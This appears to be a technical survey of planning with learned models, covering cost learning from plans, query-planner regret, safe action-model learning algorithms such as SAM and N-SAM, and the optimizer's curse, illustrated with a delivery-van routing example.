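Sometimes nobody has recorded the costs, only the plans that people chose. A navigation service may know which routes its drivers take without knowing how they weigh time against tolls or difficult junctions. Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (*On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, 2024) look for costs that make the recorded plans optimal. Their method needs only the plans and the tasks those plans solved, whereas earlier methods needed each plan's total cost. The problem resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to maximise.

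There may be no set of costs that makes every plan optimal. If one driver goes from A to B through C, and another goes from A to C through B, the first plan is optimal only if AC + CB ≤ AB, and the second only if AB + BC ≤ AC. Adding the two inequalities gives CB + BC ≤ 0, which is impossible because every action costs at least 1. A plan with a superfluous action can't be optimal either, because removing the action always lowers the plan's cost.

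Morales and colleagues therefore choose action costs that make as many recorded plans optimal as possible. For each plan, their program generates up to k alternatives that solve the same task. An optimisation program then assigns whole-number costs to maximise the number of recorded plans that cost no more than any of their alternatives. With ten recorded plans in the bartending domain and k = 100, the learned costs made all of them optimal, compared with 17% when every action cost 1. With 1,000 plans, the shares were 8% with learned costs and 6% with equal costs. In grid navigation with k = 1,000, the shares for ten plans were 81% with learned costs and 27% with equal costs, but learned costs had no advantage for 1,000 plans.

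The recorded plans came from a program that listed 100 plans for each task, so many of them probably conflicted. Plans from experienced drivers might be more consistent. But Morales and colleagues checked the learned costs only on the plans used to learn them, so we don't know whether the costs produce good plans for new tasks. Doubling all the costs also leaves the same plans optimal, so the costs have no units and can't replace predicted minutes.

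### Evidence from database query planners

Database researchers have studied the link between accuracy and plan quality on a much larger scale. When a query combines several tables, a query planner chooses the order and method for joining them. It predicts the number of rows in each intermediate result, converts these numbers into costs, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The standard measure of accuracy is the q-error, the factor by which a prediction is too high or too low, so a perfect prediction has a q-error of 1.

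Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, tested whether q-error identifies the queries that end up with bad plans. They define regret as the true cost of the chosen plan divided by that of the best plan. For four learned estimators on one benchmark, the rank correlation between a query's q-error and its regret was only 0.05, where 1 means that both measures rank the queries in the same order and 0 means no relationship. A measure of the spread in true costs among a query's plans, which uses no predictions, had a correlation of 0.54 with regret. When they ran the plans in the PostgreSQL database system and used measured running times, the correlations were −0.16 for q-error and 0.42 for the spread.

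They explain this by distinguishing small errors from large ones. Small errors can reverse a choice only if two plans have nearly equal costs. For two plans with no steps in common, the smallest error that can do so is

δ = ½ ln(A/B),

where A is the true cost of the worse plan and B that of the better one. For the van's 50-minute and 45-minute routes, δ is 0.053, so the choice is safe as long as every predicted time is within about 5% of the truth. If the ford route took 90 minutes, the predictions could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.41. With small simulated errors, 1/δ for the closest competing plan predicted regret well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.79 on two benchmarks.

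When errors are large, the planner in effect picks a plan at random, whatever the gap between plans, and regret depends on how bad the alternatives are. The average regret ratio approaches r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + …, where rₖ is the true cost of plan k divided by that of the best plan, and pₖ is the probability that errors alone give plan k the lowest predicted cost. This average is the measure that reached 0.54. For two routes of two drives each, both probabilities are ½, so the average is 1.06 if the ford route takes 50 minutes and 1.5 if it takes 90. The task with the 90-minute ford is therefore more dangerous when errors are large, although it is safer when they are small.

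The median q-errors of the four estimators ranged from 2 to about 100,000. Travel-time predictions are rarely that far off, so a van planner is probably closer to the small-error case, where better accuracy does protect against choosing a worse plan. The measure also requires the true costs of all plans, so it can identify risky tasks in a test set but not new tasks whose costs are unknown.

Other database studies mostly agree. *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021) compared estimators rather than queries, and found a correlation of about 0.04 between q-error and running time. A measure based on the cost of the chosen plans, calculated with the true row counts, had a correlation with running time between 0.81 and 0.84. Q-error can mislead because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. For one query, an estimator put the size of the final result at a seventh of its true value,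 and the planner chose a join method that took about twice as long as the alternative. When the researchers instead supplied a value seven times too high, which has the same q-error of 7, the planner chose the faster method.

*How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned models of running time with PostgreSQL's hand-written cost formula. All seven had lower median errors than the formula on a test database. But when each was used to choose join orders for 70 queries, the plans chosen with PostgreSQL's formula ran in 518 seconds, compared with 530 for the best learned model and 830 for the worst. The best possible choices would have taken 446 seconds.

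Heinrich and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. The learned models were trained on plans that a conventional planner had already optimised, and a time limit had removed many of the slowest plans. The data therefore included few bad plans, even though the models had to identify them. Similarly, a trip log contains little data on slow roads if drivers avoid them.

In Microsoft SQL Server, however, larger errors did lead to worse plans. For *Analyzing the Impact of Cardinality Estimation on Execution Plans*, Lee, Dutt and colleagues (2023) took queries that were sensitive to row counts and made every prediction wrong by a chosen factor. The median query took 1.2 times as long as with exact counts when the factor was 10, and 2.5 times as long when it was 100. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues increased all the errors in the same queries, whereas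 Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compared different queries. Reducing every error helps on average, but the size of the errors is a poor guide to which queries will slow down.

Lee and colleagues also found that even when every row count was within 10% of the truth, 3.5% of the queries took between 2 and almost 100 times as long, mostly because of mistakes in the formula that converts row counts into costs. In queries with more than 100 intermediate results, correcting a median of 3% of the predictions was enough to get the same plan as correcting all of them.

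This favours training that concentrates on the few predictions that matter. *Flow-Loss* (Negi, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to databases. Negi and colleagues faced the same zero gradient as Mandi and colleagues, so they treated the possible plans as paths through an electrical circuit in which each step's resistance is its cost. Current flows mostly along the lowest-cost path but also along its close competitors, so a small change in any of their costs changes the loss. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on q-error but led to better plans. On types of query absent from the training data, its plans ran up to 1.5 times as fast.

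### A test procedure

A low prediction error on held-out trips is therefore not enough to approve a cost model. A better test measures regret directly:

1. Set aside whole tasks, with starting points, destinations and dates that the training data does not contain. Include the conditions that matter in use, such as flood days and rush hours.
2. Obtain true costs for the alternatives as well as for the routes that vans actually took. Possible sources are a simulator, speed records from other vehicles, or a few vans sent along the other routes on purpose.
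3. Run the same planner on each task with the predicted costs and again with the true costs, then calculate the true cost of both plans. This also exposes the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the plan that looks best to be one whose cost the model underestimates. If the planner needs a repair for negative costs, use the same repair as in operation and record how often it was necessary.
4. Repeat the test with a simple baseline, such as road length divided by speed limit, and with several training runs of the learned model. A gain that is smaller than the variation between runs is no reason to switch.
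5. List the regret for each task, and report the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum along with the average.

Database researchers already judge predictions by the plans they produce. *MultiCard* (2026) feeds each estimator's predictions into the same PostgreSQL planner, runs the chosen plans on the same data, and compares their running times with those of plans chosen using exact row counts. It reports the average, the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and the maximum.

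The worst cases need separate attention because an average can hide them. If 99 deliveries have a regret of 1% and one has a regret of 200%, the average is about 3%, the same as if every delivery had a regret of 3%. For each of the worst tasks, the builder can start with the true costs and replace them with predictions one at a time, keeping each replacement that leaves the best plan unchanged. The model has to get the remaining costs right, and new measurements are most useful on those roads.

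## Learning effects that keep plans valid

When preconditions and effects are also learned from data, plans can fail because the model allows transitions that do not exist. The model can also omit real transitions, which can make solvable tasks look unsolvable.

### Measuring the two errors

Reiter and colleagues turn their counts of the two errors into precision and recall. If TP is the number of next states that the learned rules rightly allow, FP the number they wrongly allow and FN the number they miss, then

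precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Suppose the ford is passable in 40 of 100 test states. A model that allows the crossing in 50 states, including all 40, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. A planner that uses it may send the van into deep water. A model that allows the crossing in 30 of the 40 states and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Plans made with it work, but some customers get no delivery.

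Both numbers describe only the states in the test set. A model with a precision of 1 on those states can still predict a false transition in another state, and a planner searches many states outside the test set. Ruling out invalid plans requires an argument that covers every state.

### Learning from successful runs

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents an algorithm called Safe Action Model (SAM) learning. It learns from records of successful plan runs that include the complete state before and after each action. The paper defines a learned model as safe if, whenever the model allows an action in a state, the action can really be carried out there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts.

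For each action, SAM does the following:

1. It lists every fact and the opposite of every fact as preconditions, and starts with no effects.
2. For each recorded execution, it deletes the preconditions that were false just before the action.
3. It adds as an effect everything that was false before the action and true after it.

Suppose the log records six facts about each ford crossing: whether the van is at the near bank, whether it is at the far bank, whether the river is low, whether it is daylight, whether the van is loaded, and whether the van is muddy. A crossing actually requires the van to be at the near bank and the river to be low. Afterward, the van is at the far bank, no longer at the near bank, and muddy. SAM starts with twelve preconditions that contradict each other, so at first it allows no crossing. Three successful crossings change the rule as follows.

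| Crossing | State before | Preconditions left | Effects learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near bank, river low, daylight, loaded, muddy | Near bank, not far bank, river low, daylight, loaded, muddy | Far bank, not near bank |
| 2 | Near bank, river low, daylight, empty, muddy | Near bank, not far bank, river low, daylight, muddy | Far bank, not near bank |
| 3 | Near bank, river low, daylight, loaded, clean | Near bank, not far bank, river low, daylight | Far bank, not near bank, muddy |

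The final rule has two unnecessary preconditions. "Not far bank" is harmless because a van at the near bank is never at the far bank. "Daylight" rules out night deliveries, although the ford is passable at night. One successful night crossing would remove that precondition.

After two crossings, the model had not yet learned that crossing makes a van muddy. Its predictions were still correct because it allowed only vans that were already muddy to cross.

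SAM learns rules with variables, so crossings by different vans all count towards the same rule. An earlier algorithm, in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), learned each ground action separately. Juba and colleagues compare the two on a domain with one truck, one package and three places, which has ten ground actions. The earlier algorithm needs examples of all ten, whereas SAM learns the exact rules from three runs with eight actions in total.

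### Why every plan is valid

Let P and E be the learned preconditions and effects of an action, and P\* and E\* the real ones.

- *P contains every real precondition.* SAM deletes a precondition only if it was false before a successful execution, and a real precondition never is.
- *Every effect in E is real.* Facts change only through the effects of actions, so a fact that changed during the action must be in E\*.
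- *A real effect that is missing from E does no harm.* It must have been true before every recorded execution, because otherwise SAM would have seen it change. SAM therefore never deleted it from P. Wherever the learned model allows the action, this fact is already true and stays true.

So if P holds in a state, the action can be carried out there and leads to the predicted state. A plan's starting state is known, so the prediction for the first action is right. The second action then starts from a correctly predicted state, and the same argument applies to each later action until the plan reaches the goal.

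Juba and colleagues also prove that no safe model consistent with the same runs allows an action in a state where SAM's model forbids it. If the log shows only three crossings of the ford, all in daytime, a learner can't safely drop daylight as a precondition, because the log would look the same if the ford were impassable at night.

### How many runs it takes

The plans are valid from the first run onwards, but at first the model solves few tasks. Juba and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough for it to solve most of them. Let K be the number of facts that could appear in an action's rule, added up over all actions. If the number of runs m satisfies

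m ≥ (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model fails to solve at most a share ε of new tasks. The runs must solve tasks drawn at random from the same source as the new ones.

The formula comes from counting the possible models. Each fact can be required, forbidden or absent in the preconditions, and made true, made false or left alone in the effects, so there are at most 3^(2K) models. If a model is too strict for more than a share ε of the runs, the chance that m runs contain nothing to correct it is at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Multiplying this bound by the number of models and requiring the result to be at most δ gives the formula.

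For the ford, K is 6. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives (13.18 + 3.00) / 0.05, or 324 runs. Juba and colleagues get the same number for their truck domain, where K is also 6. Lowering ε to 1% raises the number of runs to 1,618. The number of vans and places does not affect the result.

In practice far fewer runs can be enough. SAM needed only one run to find the exact rules in eleven of twelve competition domains, and two runs in the twelfth. But Juba and colleagues stopped adding data when the learned rules matched the true ones, and a builder who doesn't have the true rules can't tell when they match. Benchmark states also contain little besides the facts that the rules use. A real log may include the weather, the driver and the day of the week, and each of these can remain as an unnecessary precondition.

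If new tasks differ from those in the log, the model may solve fewer of them, but its plans remain valid. The proof covers this distribution shift in the tasks, but it no longer applies if the real rules change, for example because a flood permanently deepens the ford.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that observations are complete and correct, that the vocabulary can express the real rules, and that an action always has the same outcome in the same state.

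*Missing observations.* Suppose a clean van crosses and nobody records whether it is muddy afterwards. SAM deletes "muddy" from the preconditions because the van was clean before, but adds no effect because no change was recorded. The model then predicts that clean vans stay clean, so any plan that needs a clean van on the far bank can fail. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern) presents two algorithms that remain safe when the log contains only part of each state.

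*Wrong observations.* If a faulty gauge shows high water during one successful crossing, SAM permanently deletes the precondition "river low". More data makes this more likely. If the gauge is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such reading in 324 crossings is 96%. Juba and colleagues expect that SAM can be adapted to random errors if every fact has the same error rate or the rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the actions themselves have random outcomes, a safe model seems impossible to learn, because the learner can't distinguish a precondition that the sensor sometimes misreads from a fact that merely tends to accompany success.

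A learned model can allow unsafe actions if its vocabulary can't express the real precondition. If the log doesn't record the river level, no learned rule can include it, and the model allows crossings at any level. Even when the log records the right facts, the rules may be unable to combine them correctly. Suppose a van can cross the ford if the river is low *or* its chassis is raised. The log contains an ordinary van crossing at low water and a raised van crossing at high water. SAM deletes both conditions because each was false in one of the crossings, so it allows an ordinary van to cross at high water. Juba and colleagues suggest treating each either-or combination of up to k facts as a possible precondition, which prevents this mistake but requires more runs.

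*Chance outcomes.* If the engine stalls in one crossing out of twenty, a log of three successes gives no hint of it.

### Extending the guarantee to numbers

Many preconditions depend on quantities such as water depth, load or fuel. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, by Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, extends SAM to these preconditions with an algorithm called N-SAM. N-SAM treats the values of these quantities before each successful execution of an action as a point. It allows the action only when the current values lie inside the convex hull of those points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

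Suppose vans have crossed the ford with 200 kg at a depth of 10 cm, with 800 kg at 10 cm, and with 200 kg at 40 cm. The hull is the triangle between these points. It includes 500 kg at 25 cm, which is halfway between the last two crossings, but not 800 kg at 40 cm. If the real limits are linear inequalities, such as a maximum for some weighted sum of depth and load, then any weighted average of safe points is also safe, so the whole triangle is safe. The rule is so cautious that it forbids a 200 kg load at a depth of 5 cm, because no van has crossed in water that shallow.

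N-SAM learns numeric effects by linear regression, which recovers them exactly if they are linear and the data contain no errors. For n quantities, it needs at least n + 1 observations that do not all lie in a lower-dimensional space. With two quantities, for example, three points on one line are not enough. N-SAM forbids the action until it has enough observations. N-SAM\* can use an action after a single observation because it builds the convex hull in the smaller space that the observations span. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no other safe learner can allow more from the same data.

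The formula for the number of runs has no general equivalent here. If a precondition compares two quantities, as in x ≤ y, no safe learner can be guaranteed to solve most tasks after a fixed number of examples. Such a guarantee is possible when each limit involves only one quantity.

Rounding also weakens the guarantee. If each predicted number can be off by ε and plans have at most ℓ steps, the plans are certain to work only if every recorded execution stayed at least ℓ·ε inside the real limits and the goal contains no numeric condition. Measured travel times and fuel use vary by far more than rounding error, so N-SAM's proof does not cover them.

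Mordoch and colleagues compared their algorithms with PlanMiner, a numeric learner that offers no guarantee. They used 80 training runs and 20 test tasks per domain and repeated the comparison over five splits of the data. In the table, precision and recall refer only to whether an action can be carried out, and the last column is an average over the experiments in each domain.

| Domain | N-SAM\*: precision, recall | PlanMiner: precision, recall | Tasks for which PlanMiner's model gave an inapplicable plan |
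|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 1.00, 0.64 | 0.83, 1.00 | 31% |
| Depots | 1.00, 0.36 | 1.00, 1.00 | 4% |
| Farmland | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.57, 0.90 | 75% |
| Rovers | 1.00, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.86 | 36% |
| Sailing | 1.00, 0.31 | 0.90, 1.00 | 100% |
| Zenotravel | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.99, 0.96 | 1% |

The safe models never produced an inapplicable plan. PlanMiner's model for Sailing had a precision of 0.90, yet all its plans failed. Only one of the eight actions in Sailing has numeric preconditions, and the tasks probably can't be solved without it. A mistake in those preconditions therefore affects every plan but barely lowers the average precision. In Rovers, the precision rounded to 1.00, but more than a third of the plans still failed. PlanMiner also got some numeric effects wrong in Rovers, which can make a later action impossible.

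Low recall harmed planning less than might be expected. N-SAM\* allowed only about a third of the possible actions in Farmland and Sailing, but its models solved far more test tasks than PlanMiner's in both domains, and also in Counters and Zenotravel. Many of the actions it forbade were evidently unnecessary. PlanMiner mostly did better in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers. In Rovers, the safe learners had added preconditions that block useful actions. One required a rover to carry soil-analysis equipment before it could transmit data about rocks.

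In Zenotravel, planners using PlanMiner's model found no solution for at least 95% of the tasks. The model had learned that refuelling adds a full tank to the fuel already on board, when it actually fills the tank to capacity. A wrong effect can therefore make solvable tasks look unsolvable, even when precondition recall is 0.96.

### Conditional effects and chance outcomes

Some effects occur only under certain conditions. For example, a medicine may cure flu in everyone but cause an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) presents Conditional-SAM, an algorithm for learning such effects. For each possible effect, it lists the conditions that could trigger it and deletes those that the runs contradict.

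Suppose crossings sometimes soak the packages, and the log leaves two possible causes, an open rear door and a strong current. The learned model allows a crossing only if the outcome is certain. Dry packages will get wet if both causes are present and stay dry if neither is, and wet packages will stay wet in any case. If the packages are dry and only one cause is present, the outcome is unknown, so the model forbids the crossing.

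The modeller has to limit in advance how many facts a condition can contain. Mordoch and colleagues prove that without this limit, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially.

When actions have random outcomes, a safe model can't guarantee that a plan reaches the goal, but it can bound the probabilities of those outcomes. Juba and Stern, in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, learn an interval for each transition probability, and with high probability all the intervals contain the true values. Earlier work assumed that an action changes each fact independently. That assumption is wrong for the ford, because a van that stalls in the river both fails to reach the bank and gets its packages wet.

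*Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) drops this assumption. Each action has a small number of possible outcomes, and each outcome can change any number of facts together. The learned model allows an action only where its description of these outcomes is accurate. If the example runs achieve goals of a certain kind, the model also contains plans that achieve such goals, with high probability. Learning time and the number of example runs needed grow only polynomially, as long as the number of outcomes per action has a fixed limit.

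### Learning without a guarantee

Most learners look for a model that is consistent with the data, but a consistent model can allow actions that would fail. Juba and colleagues describe a model with the right effects and no preconditions. No successful run can contradict it, because every action in the log was possible when someone carried it out. SAM avoids this problem by keeping every precondition that the data hasn't refuted. A learner that doesn't do this needs another way to rule out actions.

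#### Differentiable learning of action schemas

Reiter and colleagues train their neural network, DIAS, on states and action names alone. The training data might show that a van drove, for example, but not which van or where it went. The network must work out which objects each action involved while learning how likely each fact is to be a precondition or an effect. Training prioritises correct predictions of the next state and, among models that predict equally well, favours those with few effects and many preconditions. After training, a threshold turns the probabilities into ordinary symbolic rules.

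The table shows the results for 14 domains with ten training runs each. A run is sound if its precision on the test states is exactly 1, and complete if its recall is exactly 1.

| Domain | Precision | Recall | Sound runs | Complete runs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains, each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hanoi | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Logistics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
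| Sokoban | 1.00 | 0.98 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Satellite, modified | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The network learned nine domains perfectly in every run, even though the log named no objects. In the Satellite domain, average precision was 0.98 and average recall was 0.99, but all ten models had both kinds of error, so these averages are a poor measure of safety.

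The preference for many preconditions resembles SAM's starting point and matters just as much. DIAS learned exact models in 56 of 70 test runs. Without this preference, 64 runs still produced complete models, but only 12 produced sound ones. The preference also causes the same kind of mistake as the daylight rule. In the one incomplete Logistics run, the learned rule allowed unloading only in cities with a location besides the airport, because every city in the training problem had one.

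Noise makes SAM unsafe, but DIAS tolerates some of it. With an average of two wrong facts per transition, DIAS learned exact rules for two domains in all five runs. But an average of one wrong fact per transition prevented it from learning exact rules in Blocks, Driverlog, Logistics, Spanner and Visitall.

#### STRIPS-WM

*STRIPS-WM* starts from even less information. Each training example is an image, an action's ID number and the image that followed. The system groups the images into abstract states, and a constraint solver then creates yes-or-no facts and finds preconditions and effects that reproduce the recorded transitions. A classifier learns to predict these facts from new images, so a planner can work from images of the start and the goal.

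To learn any preconditions, the system has to treat missing actions as evidence. If nobody recorded an action in a state, the solver tries to forbid it there. The rule becomes too strict if the action is missing only because nobody tried it. The solver can also make exceptions and allow an unrecorded action, which may make the rule too permissive.

The researchers tested 200 pairs of start and goal images for each plan length. The system reached the goal every time in a block-stacking task and in a table-setting task with real photographs. Success fell on longer plans only in the simulated table-setting task, which had 12,000 recorded transitions and 101 states, even though the model matched the data exactly. A longer plan gives the planner more chances to use an unobserved transition, and a single invalid transition makes the plan fail.

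The number of exceptions doesn't explain the difference, because the solver made more of them in the photographic task (13), where every plan worked, than in the simulated one (9). Many unrecorded actions must therefore have been possible. Forbidding all of them would also have reduced the number of tasks solved. On the photographs, a search restricted to recorded transitions solved 93.5% of the tasks, while the learned rules solved 100%.

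The vocabulary also limited the system. When a simulated robot arm carried out the plans, it sometimes left an object between two of the known positions. The learned facts could not describe such a scene, and the system never recovered from it.

#### Active exploration

A learner can also find out what is impossible by trying it. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, a method that chooses its own experiments. It keeps several candidate rules for each action and looks for actions on which they disagree. If one candidate requires low water for crossing a ford and another requires daylight, crossing at low water in the dark will distinguish them, but another low-water crossing in daylight will not. A wrong prediction lowers a candidate's score without eliminating it, so one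 faulty observation does little damage.

Jewett and colleagues gave each method 100 actions to learn from, then tested it on harder tasks. OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from demonstrations by a planner that knew the true rules, with some random actions mixed in.

| Domain | Tasks completed with OHCAM | Tasks completed with Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
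| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's low scores in the larger domains to having only 100 actions to learn from, too few to remove unnecessary conditions, which left its rules too strict. On a real robot arm, where about 5% of the data were wrong, OHCAM learned from 250 actions and solved all the test tasks, while Conditional-SAM failed because of these errors.

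The comparison counts completed tasks, so a task without a plan and a task whose plan failed count the same, although they are very different for a dispatcher. Conditional-SAM's failures in simulation, where the data had no errors, should all be missing plans. OHCAM's failures in CityCar may include plans that went wrong during execution. OHCAM also has to be free to attempt actions that fail, which is acceptable for a robot stacking blocks on a table but not when it means sending vans into a flooded river.

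### Choosing between safety and solved tasks

A safe model suits domains where a failed action is expensive or irreversible, the log is accurate, and someone can handle the tasks the planner can't solve. With noisy sensors or little data, a permissive model may be the only one that solves enough tasks. Its plans then need an independent check, and the system needs a way to recover or repair the plan after a failure. Plan length also matters, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up.

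A builder can also keep two models, one cautious and one permissive. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) learns a sound model, whose plans are all valid, and a complete model, which allows everything the data do not rule out. The online learner of Mordoch and colleagues similarly refines a safe model and a more optimistic one, using both successful and failed actions. The planner can use any plan from the sound model. A plan that only the complete model yields may work, but it needs a check or a trial first. If the complete model yields no plan, the task has no solution.

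After the three daytime crossings, the complete model for the ford has no preconditions, because the log contains no failures. If a van at the near bank then tries to cross in daylight at high water and has to turn back, "river low" is the only one of the sound model's four preconditions that was false. It must therefore be a real precondition, so the complete model gains it. The two models still differ on night crossings at low water, which one supervised attempt would resolve. If the van gets across, the sound model loses "daylight", and if it doesn't, the complete model gains it.

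## Allowing for the search's preference for overrated plans

A planner with predicted costs compares many plans and returns the one with the lowest predicted total. That total can be low because the plan's true cost is low or because the model underestimates it, and the search can't distinguish these cases. The returned plan therefore tends to cost more than predicted, even if the predictions are right on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for any decision that picks the best of several uncertain estimates.

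### Why the chosen plan costs more than predicted

Let r(p) be the true cost of a plan p and c(p) = r(p) + ε(p) its predicted cost, where the error ε(p) is zero on average. Call the truly cheapest plan b and the plan with the lowest predicted cost s. The planner chose s, so c(s) ≤ c(b). The true costs alone determine which plan is b, so the average of c(b) is r(b). No plan is truly cheaper than b, so r(b) ≤ r(s). Together these give

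average of c(s) ≤ r(b) ≤ average of r(s).

On average, the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the true cost of the best plan, b, and its true cost is no lower. The average predicted cost is strictly below b's true cost whenever prediction errors can make another plan's predicted cost lower than b's.

Suppose several routes each actually take 100 minutes, and their predicted times have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The more routes the planner compares, the lower the predicted time of the route it picks tends to be.

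| Routes compared | Average predicted time of the chosen route | Lowest average the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 84.6 | 78.5 |
| 30 | 79.6 | 73.9 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 | 67.6 | 62.8 |

With ten routes, the planner promises the customer 85 minutes, but the customer waits 100. The regret is zero because every route is equally good, yet the promised time is 15 minutes too short. A test on randomly chosen trips would not show this bias, because the predictions are right on average over all routes and too low on average only for the routes that the planner selects.

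The last column comes from a bound that Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, use to explain planning failures. If errors have a typical size σ, the chosen plan's predicted cost is on average at most

σ√(2 ln N)

below its true cost, where N is the number of plans compared. The average regret is at most twice this amount. The proof of the second bound starts again from c(s) ≤ c(b), which rearranges to r(s) − r(b) ≤ ε(b) − ε(s). The regret is therefore never larger than the gap between the highest and the lowest error.

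Both bounds assume that errors average zero, do not depend on the true costs, and are large no more often than in a normal distribution. A travel-time model that sometimes misses a road closure and is wrong by hours breaks the last assumption. The set of plans must also be fixed before the errors are known. The errors may depend on one another, but the optimism approaches the bound only if they are independent and the plans are about equally good.

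The curse is weaker when the plans' true costs differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average disappointment for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. In units of the errors' standard deviation, it is 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbours are 1 apart, 0.21 when they are 2 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. For routes of 100, 110 and 120 minutes and errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the chosen route would take 5.4 minutes longer than predicted on average, and the planner would find the best route 73% of the time. The original paper reported only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a mistake in the simulation.

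Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of this "winner's curse", which reports that in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The review also reports that groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

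Routes in a road network overlap, so the errors in their predicted times are not independent. Suppose a trip has ten stages, each with a choice of two roads. Every road truly takes 10 minutes, and its prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3.2 minutes. There are 1,024 routes, and each route's error has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The planner takes the road with the lower prediction at each stage. That prediction is on average 1.8 minutes too low, so the planner predicts about 82 minutes for a trip that takes 100. The underestimate is smaller than it would be with 1,000 independent routes, but it grows in proportion to the length of the trip. On a trip of 40 stages, a route picked at random has a typical error of about 5%, because errors on different roads partly cancel. The prediction for the planner's route is still 18% too low, because the planner picked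 an underestimated road at most stages.

A builder therefore can't measure a planner's benefit from its own predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal and found that all but two had used a model's predictions to estimate benefits in this way. Researchers commonly defend such estimates by saying that the model is accurate and well calibrated, that the historical data came from random assignment, or that they used separate samples to choose decisions and to evaluate them. The paper shows that even when all of these are true, the estimates can still include large false benefits. To estimate a planner's savings, a builder needs the true costs of the plans it chose.

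### Errors that change the choice and errors that do not

An error that changes the predicted cost of every plan by the same amount does not affect which plan the search chooses. If all routes start on the same street, a wrong prediction for that street changes every total equally. In the robot experiments of Jia and colleagues, between half and two thirds of the squared prediction error was common to all candidate plans for a task. An error that multiplies every cost by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, although it makes predicted arrival times and deadline checks wrong.

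An error that is the same for every *action* can change which plan the planner chooses, because plans have different numbers of actions. Suppose a model leaves out the wait at junctions and so predicts every drive 2 minutes too short. It predicts 39 minutes for a route of three drives that truly takes 45, and 34 minutes for a route of eight drives that truly takes 50, so the planner chooses the slower route. Underestimating every action favours plans with many actions. Overestimating every action favours plans with few, as does the constant that *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* adds to remove negative costs.

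Unequal uncertainty also distorts the planner's choice. Suppose the highway is known to take 100 minutes, and ten little-used back roads each truly take 110, with independent, normally distributed prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Each back road has a 31% chance of being predicted to take less than 100 minutes, so there is a 97.5% chance that at least one of them will be. The planner therefore almost always sends the van down a back road and loses 10 minutes, even though each road's predictions are right on average. As the number of uncertain options grows, the planner becomes more likely to reject a good option that it knows well.

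### Search failures and scoring failures

The clearest measurements of this effect come from experiments in November 2026 on robots that plan with visual world models. A neural network receives a camera image and a sequence of movements and predicts the features of the image that would follow. Unlike symbolic planners, these systems have no written facts, preconditions or effects. The cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted features and those of a picture of the goal. Most of the planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws several hundred random action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences near those, and repeats this 15 to 30 times.

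When such a planner fails, either the search or the model may be at fault. Jia and colleagues tell these cases apart using tasks with a known solution, such as a recorded human demonstration. They compare the model's predicted cost for this solution with the lowest predicted cost among the plans that the search tried. If the known solution has the lower predicted cost, the search missed a plan that the model ranks above all those it tried, which they call a search failure. Otherwise, the model ranks a bad plan at least as high as a good one, which is a scoring failure.

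On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of these failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 plans recorded from the search. Jia and colleagues ran the 900 plans for each task in a simulator and found that choosing the best one every time would have solved only 3 of the 20 failed tasks, so better scoring of the same plans would have helped little.

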